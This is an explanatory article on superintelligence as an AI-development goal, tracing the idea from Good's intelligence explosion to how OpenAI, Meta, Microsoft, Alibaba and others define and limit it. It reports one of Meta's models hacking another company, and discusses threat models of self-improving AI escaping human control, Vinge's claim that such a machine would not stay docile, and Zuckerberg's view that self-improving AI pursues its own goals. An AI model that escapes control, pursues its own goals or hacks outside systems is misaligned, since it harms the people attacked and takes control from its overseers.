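# Superintelligence as the goal of AI development: the visions and their critics

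## What is superintelligence, and where did the idea come from?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would far exceed humans at almost every kind of intellectual work. Most writers distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would match a person across most cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now treat AGI as a target for the coming decade and superintelligence as the next step.

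The idea of superintelligence is much older than the companies now pursuing it. Its core is a 1965 argument that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, and so could start a series of improvements that left human intelligence behind. For decades people discussed the argument mainly outside universities, in essays, popular books and internet forums, before it reached people with the money to act on it. The terms never acquired settled definitions, so a claim that superintelligence is near, or impossible, depends heavily on how capable the speaker thinks a machine must be to qualify.

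### Where each definition sets the bar

The best-known definition of AGI comes from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, also from OpenAI, uses the looser wording "generally smarter than humans". When Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, restated the mission in *Our principles* in April 2026, he did not define AGI. He has also called it "a very sloppy term". Time reported in January 2025 that a private agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, tied AGI to a system able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, then $100 billion.

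Discussions of superintelligence usually start with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word popular. Bostrom's definition, as Time quotes it, covers any mind that "greatly exceeds" human intellectual ability in almost every field of interest. The definition does not depend on jobs or prices. It leaves open how much counts as "greatly", and whether the comparison is with individual people or whole organisations.

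*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes replacing the single threshold with a series of levels. It grades a system on breadth (narrow or general) and on performance. Performance is measured against adults who already have the skill, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. The lowest level, "Emerging", is about that of an unskilled person, and the paper places the ChatGPT of 2023 there. "Competent" means at least the median skilled adult, "Expert" the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. To be rated at a given level as a general AI, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but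 narrow. A system both superhuman and general would be artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

Morris and colleagues also placed older definitions of AGI on their ladder. OpenAI's charter definition fits best at "Exceptional", one rung below superintelligence. They think "Competent", the level of the median adult and three rungs below superintelligence, is probably the best catch-all for many of the other definitions. This explains many misunderstandings, because two people can both announce AGI and mean very different machines.

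A later DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets AGI and ASI further apart. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It compares ASI with an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform such a group on virtually any task and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem.

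They considered a stricter test, on which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to the results. They dropped it, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would have no role left. Even if people had no cognitive work to contribute, someone would still have to direct the machine towards outputs that people find worth having. They also admit that the boundary of superintelligence is not sharp. A system at expert level in every field, and above it in none, would "arguably" already be a kind of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything. A formal scale, the Legg-Hutter score, underlies the informal definitions and averages performance over all computable tasks.

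Other researchers have tried to define AGI using methods from human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems from 0 to 100 per cent across ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, and found that systems at the time could solve roughly half of the test items, which were often simple. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the human abilities that an AGI should match. Both are useful for tracking progress towards human-level AI but help little beyond that, because a scale on which 100 per cent means AGI cannot measure anything higher.

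Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Definitions of superintelligence differ widely in what they imply about a system that can produce such a proof.

| Definition | Who the system has to beat | Verdict on the proof |
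| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI, OpenAI charter | People in most paid work | Barely relevant: proving theorems is a tiny part of the economy |
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | The median person, on most cognitive tasks | Far over the bar here, but no AGI if it fails at enough ordinary tasks |
| ASI, Morris and colleagues | Every individual, on most cognitive tasks | Superhuman at this one task, since no person had managed it |
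| Superintelligence, Bostrom (in Time) | Humans in virtually all domains, by a wide margin | Ahead in one domain; "greatly" is a judgement call |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Nobody knows |

The last verdict is hard to reach because nobody has ever put ten thousand specialists on a single conjecture in quantum computing for a decade, so nobody can say whether they would have found the proof. The DeepMind standard is clear as a thought experiment, but an observer could apply it with confidence only to feats so extreme that no plausible group of experts would have managed them.

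### From an obituary to an "intelligence explosion"

Histories of the idea often begin with John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to design the first modern computers. The evidence is a single sentence in an obituary by his friend Ulam, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, published in 1958. Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, such as by going to infinity. The sentence appears in a page of reminiscences about von Neumann's character, just after a remark that people might one day lose interest in science. It does not mention thinking machines, and it is a paraphrase from memory. When Ulam (1957) sent a first draft of the obituary to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, he apologised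 for having written it in haste for a deadline.

The record indicates that the two men talked about runaway technological change, but it doesn't show that von Neumann foresaw superintelligence. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer and mathematician who did more than anyone to attach the word "singularity" to AI, acknowledged in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind.

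Alan Turing is a better candidate for the first clear statement. Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Turing gave no detailed mechanism for a runaway increase in intelligence. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, supplied one, first in a 1959 sketch and then in a widely cited paper.

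Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins from the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper puts forward a theory of how assemblies of brain cells produce thought, and Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use "vast artificial neural circuitry", which has aged well. The famous argument takes up only a few lines. Laid out in steps, it runs:

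1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine could do the same, and so could its successor. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
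6. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good did not explain why the machine could outdo itself. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. Vinge quotes Good's closing condition about docility, but Chalmers ends the quotation just before it, which makes Good sound much more optimistic.

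Good's logic is tidy, but an explosion requires the further assumption that the gains don't shrink too fast, which his few lines don't include. His argument implies a series of ever better machines, but doesn't specify how much better each one is or how long it takes to build. If each gain were half the previous one, the machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never reach twice the first.

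Chalmers made the argument for superintelligence clearer by separating its premises. In his notation, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise has a time limit (within centuries for AI, within decades for each later step) and an exception for "defeaters" such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. A critic has to reject at least one premise or the assumption behind all three, that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems.

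Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Good (1970) repeated the forecast, this time saying "within a few decades", and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, from which AI dates its start as a field. His short essay *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) laid out a series of milestones. One is a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the areas it was designed for. After it comes a machine with the capacity of the entire computer science community, which Solomonoff put at several thousand creative people, and then one with many times that capacity. DeepMind's researchers would use the same yardstick in 2026, comparing a machine with a whole profession. In Solomonoff's model, artificial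 researchers speed up progress in the hardware they run on, and growth becomes infinite after about eleven years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop holding as growth approaches that point. A later transcriber added up his intervals and got a date between 2022 and 2076 for the last milestone.

Vinge called this the Singularity. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The influential version was a paper he wrote ten years later for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years (by 2023), and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added, more cautiously, that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

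Vinge changed Good's idea in two lasting ways. Good hoped the machine would be docile, but Vinge replied that a machine that intelligent would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that no one could stop its development, even if every government feared it, because each advance brings such a large military and economic advantage that a ban would only let someone else get there first.

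Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. Many later writers blur this distinction. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would ever reach a human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. Genewein and colleagues list speed, memory and perfect copying as advantages of digital minds. These are largely forms of weak superhumanity, although Genewein and colleagues expect them to add up to a great deal.

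"Singularity" has had several meanings since. In the strict sense, it is growth that becomes infinite in finite time, as in Solomonoff's equations. People also use it more loosely, in a sense closer to Vinge's, for the point past which nobody can foresee what AI-driven change will bring. Chalmers used it for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not growth becomes infinite.

### How the idea reached the companies

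Universities mostly ignored the subject. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that Good's article had made little impression at the time, and that later discussion had taken place largely in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by an independent organisation, the Singularity Institute. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, had published a short version of the speed argument in 1996. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the workers are computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, approaching a total of four years. He forecast a singularity by 2021, but later marked the article obsolete and stopped defending the hardware extrapolation behind it.

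The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, and returned to the theme in 2024 with *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He based his case more on long trends of accelerating technology than on Good's loop, and in the 2005 book he forecast human-level AI by 2030. Academics also began to join the discussion. Chalmers's paper grew out of an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, and in it he thanks Marcus Hutter, among others, for comments. Hutter had developed a mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent.

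That theory reached DeepMind through Shane Legg, a co-founder who had helped to develop it. The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, but according to Morris and colleagues, Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists from 2001. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), on the theoretical limits of intelligent machines, and co-founded DeepMind two years later. He co-wrote both the 2023 ladder and the 2026 report. Hutter also co-wrote the report, which cites Good, Solomonoff, Kurzweil, Chalmers and Bostrom. It is harder to establish how much Legg's co-founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, took from the same texts, and the evidence is mostly later interviews.

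The idea reached OpenAI through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Elon Musk promoted the book on Twitter, warning that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates recommended it too. The article added that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction. Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic, Time reports, and wrote in a 2015 essay that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In December of that year, he and Musk were among the founders of OpenAI.

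The stronger claim, that Bostrom's book won over Silicon Valley, owes a lot to a critic, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski. In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), he rebuilt Bostrom's case as six premises: minds exist; brains are ordinary matter; the space of possible minds extends far past the human one; hardware can still get much faster; an artificial mind would work at electronic speed; and whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself. He said the argument had persuaded Musk, Stephen Hawking and "a whole raft of Silicon Valley investors and billionaires". Cegłowski thinks the argument is a trap for clever people, and his summary, though lively, isn't a substitute for the book. The premise about what an AI would want plays no part in Good's version, where people could ask the machine for a better design. Musk's public statements support what Cegłowski said about him,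 but the talk doesn't name the investors.

Admiration for Bostrom's book does not prove that it led to OpenAI. In *The OpenAI Mission*, two other founders, Brockman and Sutskever, trace the company's purpose to the "founding vision" of AI research in the 1950s, the conjecture that a machine could simulate every aspect of learning and intelligence. In this account, OpenAI is finishing an old scientific project, and the explanation does not depend on Bostrom's influence. The two accounts are compatible, but the documents do establish that Altman and Musk regarded superhuman AI as a mortal danger around the time they helped set up a laboratory to build general AI. The 2018 charter gives the reasoning that connected this fear to the decision to build AGI. OpenAI had to be at the front of the field itself to have any influence over what AGI does to society, because "policy and safety advocacy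 alone would be insufficient".

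## How do AI companies present general intelligence as a step towards superintelligence?

OpenAI's 2018 charter presents AGI as the entire goal and does not mention superintelligence. It deals mainly with who should benefit from AGI and how to avoid a careless race in the final stages of its development. Since then, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba have all made superintelligence a goal. OpenAI, Microsoft and Alibaba now present AGI as a step towards it, while Meta leaves the term out. The companies' leaders disagree about what superintelligence is for, who should direct it and whether anyone should limit its abilities.

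### OpenAI, from a charter to a ceiling

OpenAI's presentation of superintelligence changed over several years. In 2023 the company wrote about it mostly as a hazard to prepare for. That May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published a short note, "Governance of superintelligence", which proposed an international inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Two months later OpenAI set up a research team, co-led by Sutskever, to work out how people could control a machine cleverer than themselves.

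In September 2024, Altman wrote in "The Intelligence Age", an essay on his personal website, that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", though it could take longer. The phrase is imprecise, since two thousand days from then ends in March 2030 and four thousand in September 2035. He based the forecast on one observation, that deep learning, the method behind current AI, worked and kept getting predictably better as people gave it more resources. He expected the benefits to begin with personal teams of AI experts and tutors for every child, and eventually to include a repaired climate and "the discovery of all of physics". One danger he named was that, without enough chips and energy, people would fight wars over AI and it would end up mostly as a tool for the rich. OpenAI took up the phrase "Intelligence Age", which has been the name of a section of its newsroom since August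 2026.

Altman stated the new order of goals most clearly in "Reflections", a post from January 2025. He was now confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI was therefore beginning to aim past AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", a phrase he did not define. He argued that superintelligent tools could speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people manage alone, which would in turn increase prosperity.

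By June 2025 Altman was describing the process as under way. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in "The Gentle Singularity", as AI News (2025) reported. (An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing returns.) Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* quoted his statement that OpenAI is "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. Altman said researchers should first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and robots able to do real-world tasks in 2027. The first forecast held. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's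 model Claude released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the community around the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

OpenAI's statements in 2026 are harder to line up. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, never used the word superintelligence at all. (Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist.) They gave OpenAI three goals:

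- An automated AI researcher. They think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's own research, alongside its staff, by March 2028.
- Faster scientific progress and economic growth, with the gains widely shared.
- A "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth.

Altman had seemed to leave AGI behind eighteen months earlier, but it was back as a consumer product. He and Pachocki still plan to go beyond it, and they expect AI doing AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years. They called a fully automated world unfulfilling and dangerous, and wanted an international body that could arrange a slowdown if safety work fell behind. A month later, Altman announced that the singularity had arrived, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An expert replied that the evidence at hand, a security breach involving OpenAI and the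 model-hosting site Hugging Face, did not prove that it had.

The question of who would control the result became more pressing in the autumn. In October, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had told staff about three ways of developing AI safely that people in the industry had discussed. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, gives the details. The leading laboratories could merge. One company could get far enough ahead to stop all the others, or "melt" their chips, in the phrase of The Information's headline. Or governments could create an inspectorate like the atomic energy agency, which would let companies carry on but check them once a model passed certain thresholds. Altman preferred the inspectorate and rejected the single winner. He also told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while it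 waited for everyone to agree. This contrasts with OpenAI's charter, which promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Brockman and the company. They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they now also want limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the laboratories would agree on these limits together and would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

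How odd this sounds depends on where superintelligence begins. Morris and colleagues place it just above the best individual, so developers could reach it and stop slightly beyond it. Genewein and colleagues require a system to outdo a huge organisation of experts, and by that definition a ceiling set "relative to people" might well stop developers before they reached superintelligence.

### Meta and the superintelligence that helps with the baking

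Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2024 that the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence. On 30 June 2025 he told employees that Meta was combining its AI teams into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It would be led by Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI until Meta paid about $14 billion for almost half of it that month. A month later Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that he had begun to see "glimpses" of Meta's AI systems slowly improving themselves, and concluded that superintelligence was "now in sight". Neither the letter nor the much longer essay that followed a year later mentions AGI.

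In the letter, Zuckerberg asked what people should use superintelligence for. He accused others in the industry of wanting to direct it centrally, to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". He said Meta would give everyone their own superintelligence to help them reach their goals, make things and be better friends, probably through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He mentioned only briefly that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download and modify.

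Meta's August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, provides the argument missing from the letter. It argues that people's values conflict, so no single machine could be benevolent to everyone and trying to perfect one is futile. On this view, the danger of superintelligence comes from unequal access. Zuckerberg gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer: if only one person had one, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would work better than it does now. He applies the same reasoning to computer security and business, and concludes that safety comes from distributing superintelligence widely, so that many agents serve many people and check one another.

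The courtroom is a favourable example because a court is designed for two sides with matching resources to contest a case. Biological weapons lack this symmetry, since an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes time. For biology, Zuckerberg instead proposes tighter control of physical materials, faster approval of treatments, and a change of strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. He also argues, correctly, that there are few precedents from which to judge the risk, but this makes the risk uncertain and doesn't show that it is low.

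One benefit he describes is an agent that watches him train, monitors his sleep and plans recipes to bake with his daughter. He also expects that scientists will be able to cure or prevent all diseases much sooner than the end of the century, the target he and his wife had set for their research charity. He expects superintelligence's main contribution to be "invention, not automation". He thinks that because computing power will always be finite, people will do better to use it to invent valuable things than to replace existing workers, and he predicts more jobs over time.

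Zuckerberg admits that self-improving AI complicates this picture. A laboratory that doesn't let its AI spend much of its computing power on improving itself will fall behind. Yet a self-improving system might get a hundred times more intelligence from each unit of electricity, in which case it could overpower everyone else combined. A system a hundred times as efficient as all the others would match them with about 1 per cent of the world's hardware, because 1 per cent times a hundred is roughly equal to the remaining 99 per cent.

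Zuckerberg proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in AI self-improvement while committing the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. But his own figures imply that everyone else would need the efficiency gains quickly, as well as a majority of the hardware. He hopes that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at about the same time, which would help, but nothing he proposes in the essay would ensure it.

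He also claims that an AI improving itself is "by definition" pursuing its own goals, and that this need not be harmful as long as people hold the balance of power. OpenAI's plan contradicts this definition, because Altman and Pachocki want their automated researcher to stay steerable and accountable to people throughout.

The essay's firmest limit is on Meta itself, whose independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. This is more than the letter offered. However, Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes and can in principle replace the directors. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came out days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life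 Institute, an AI safety charity, asking why Meta thinks anyone could control something so much faster and more capable than people.

Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, sounded closer to Aguirre than to Zuckerberg that November. Two days after Anthropic's mathematician announced the Riemann result, he warned that superintelligence was arriving soon, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, or over a machine a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He also attacked the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable, and rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Wang and Zuckerberg can both be right if constraints would keep people in control. But the main constraint in Zuckerberg's essay is a division of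 computing power, and he never says how much capability is too much.

### Microsoft's bounded version

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft AI, sets out Microsoft's position in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). He puts AGI and superintelligence on one scale, where AGI is often seen as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it. He expects a superintelligence to have an open-ended ability to learn how to learn, and so to keep improving. He asks how anyone could contain a machine designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. Every developer, start-up and government would have to do so continually and forever, and bad actors and "garage tinkerers" would add to the problem. He writes that nobody he has met in industry, research or policy has a reassuring answer.

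His response is to build something else under a similar name. "Humanist superintelligence" would consist of systems aimed at particular problems, with real restrictions on their autonomy, subordinate to people by design. He picks out these uses:

- A cheap AI companion for anyone who wants one, to take on some of the mental load of everyday life. It would push back when that was in the person's interest, and support human relationships without replacing them.
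- Medical superintelligence, with expert-level diagnosis as well as planning and prediction in clinics. He expects it within a few years.
- Plentiful clean energy. He predicts cheap and abundant renewable power and storage before 2040, with AI helping to design materials, run grids and crack fusion.

Only the medical example comes with a measurement. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, scored 85 per cent on hard case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors scored about 20 per cent at most. That gap is large, but it would be smaller in a real hospital, because the doctors in the comparison worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines.

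Suleyman initially defines superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond people at all tasks, so a system that excels only at diagnosis doesn't qualify. Morris and colleagues would classify it as superhuman narrow AI, alongside AlphaFold. Microsoft's plan may be safer precisely because the systems are narrow, but the company still uses the word "superintelligence" for systems without the breadth that made it frightening. A companion that helps anyone to learn, act and be productive is also hard to class as narrow, because it would need to be fairly general to work at all. Suleyman also concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, so a company that accepts limits needs its competitors to accept them too.

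### Alibaba, Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, gave the most literal account of AGI as a step on the way. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* is an English transcript of a speech he gave in Hangzhou in September 2025. In it he called AGI seemingly inevitable and "a new beginning", and divided the road to ASI into three stages:

1. AI learns from humans. The internet turned most human knowledge into text, and large models developed general reasoning from it.
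2. AI assists humans. Given a goal, it breaks down the task, uses and builds tools, and writes code. Wu placed the world of 2025 here.
3. AI surpasses humans by improving itself. It needs raw data for this, and the ability to rebuild its own training systems and learn from every interaction.

Wu does not assign AGI to a stage, but he calls better coding, in the second stage, a necessary step towards it. He thinks AI has advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and code because people created those fields and recorded them in text. In other fields, he says, AI learns from second-hand summaries instead of raw data. For example, a car company plans next year's model from customer surveys, but an AI with direct access to all the data from the vehicles could design a far better one. If he is right, reaching superintelligence will take much more than larger models, because AI will also need raw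 data from factories, cars and laboratories.

In Wu's account, AGI would free people from 80 per cent of routine work, and ASI would then produce "super scientists" and engineers to work on disease, new materials, climate change and interstellar travel. He sets no limits on any of this. Wu also uses the speech to promote Alibaba's cloud business. He expects the world to have only five or six giant AI cloud platforms, one of them Alibaba's, and announced that the company was investing 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in AI infrastructure over three years.

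In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In a statement of a few paragraphs, they announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", without mentioning AGI as a milestone. They planned to raise capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and argued that a company with no intermediate product to sell could resist commercial pressure. They did not say what superintelligence was supposed to do for people.

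Sutskever has since qualified the plan. In a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people can see what it is like. He also objected to the idea of AGI as a finished mind that can already do everything. He said humans aren't AGIs in that sense, because they lack most knowledge and learn as they go. His superintelligence would be more like an extremely quick student, sent out to learn every job.

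Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has mostly avoided the terms "general intelligence" and "superintelligence". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI". In its March 2025 advice to the White House, the company used that phrase for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on their own. It expected them by late 2026 or early 2027. A machine at that level across most fields would rank near the top of Morris and colleagues' scale, where superintelligence begins. Huxiu reports that in October 2026 Anthropic promised a policy framework on the speed of AI research by 15 January 2027, out of concern that AI systems automating research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can govern them.

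Google DeepMind is a partial exception. Its researchers have written at length about the path from AGI to ASI, but its head, Demis Hassabis, still talks mainly about AGI. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* that Hassabis told Axios today's AI agents are a "practice run" for AGI.

| Company | Goal | What the company means by it | Stated limits |
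| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | "Personal AGI" for all; superintelligence under a ceiling | No definition in Altman's essays of 2024 and 2025 | Caps relative to people, agreed between laboratories |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | "Beyond human capacity" | Directors approve safety criteria; most computing power serves people's goals |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Far beyond people at everything, but in practice one field at a time | Narrow domains, restricted autonomy |
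| Alibaba | ASI | Surpasses human cognition and improves itself | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | No definition in the founding statement | Safety stays ahead of capability |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Nobel-level or better in most disciplines | Framework on the pace of research, promised for January 2027 |

### A government adopts the word

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people had in mind when they coined the older term. Trump had hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch a few hours before signing the order, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating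 era of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" gives the term the meaning that existing US law gives "artificial intelligence": a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. That definition plausibly covers a spam filter. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) notes that the order changes the name but not what it refers to. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

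Agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that uses "Super Intelligence" to announce the department's main effort, then uses "AI" four times further down. The governor of California ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would use the new one only for a frontier model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government declares that the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it, although under the order's definition every competitor achieved it decades ago.

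The renaming makes it less clear what a ban on superintelligence would cover. Senator Bernie Sanders wants such a ban, but "superintelligence" is now the executive branch's official word for all AI, including spam filters.

### Why the goal moved

The companies say they are looking beyond AGI because it came to look close. Altman says so almost outright in "Reflections", where he moves on to superintelligence because he is confident about AGI. Wu calls AGI inevitable, and Suleyman says that models able to reason through problems had taken the field past an inflection point. The timing fits, since the first such models appeared in late 2024 and most of these statements followed within a year. But OpenAI was already writing about superintelligence in 2023, when its best model could not reliably do a day's work of any kind. The explanation also fits Meta poorly. Osmonbekov quotes an analyst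 who called Meta a laggard in AI, and it is not obvious that a company behind in the race to AGI is in a position to announce a race to superintelligence.

Altman has also complained about the term AGI. He called it "very sloppy" early in 2025, and that August he told CNBC that it was not a very useful term. He has a point, since plausible definitions range from the ability of the median adult to nearly the best in the world. But his complaint is a weak explanation for the move to "superintelligence", which is no clearer. A company that disliked vagueness might instead do what Anthropic did, which was to choose a plain phrase and list what the system should be able to do.

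OpenAI also had a more specific, financial reason to be careful about declaring AGI. Its agreements with Microsoft licensed OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had been reached. Microsoft had committed some $13 billion to the company, and a single declaration by the board could have ended its access to the most valuable systems. The private test based on $100 billion of profits made such a declaration harder. But OpenAI could talk about superintelligence without triggering any terms in the contract.

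The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may have pushed Altman towards the word "superintelligence", but it also gave him a motive to talk about AGI. A company renegotiating with its largest backer gains leverage by saying that AGI is near, and Altman said roughly that in "Reflections". In October 2025 the two companies announced new terms. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any claim of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI. Declaring AGI would therefore change much less under the contract, and eight months later OpenAI was promising a personal AGI to everyone on Earth. This sequence suggests that the clause had some effect on OpenAI's language, but nothing in the public record proves it.

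Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI kept it from pursuing AGI on its own. New terms published on 28 October 2025 allowed it to do so, and Suleyman announced Microsoft's superintelligence team nine days later. The new terms explain the timing of the announcement, but not why he chose the word "superintelligence" over "AGI".

That choice looks more like recruitment and branding. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's technology chief replied that such sums were only for a few senior roles. When pay is that high, a laboratory's stated purpose is one of the few things left to compete on, and researchers at leading laboratories have little reason to leave to help build the second AGI. Suleyman (2025), in *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, defines humanist superintelligence in a few lines,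 above a list of the areas where the team is hiring. Gross left Safe Superintelligence, which he had co-founded about a year earlier, for Meta's new laboratory.

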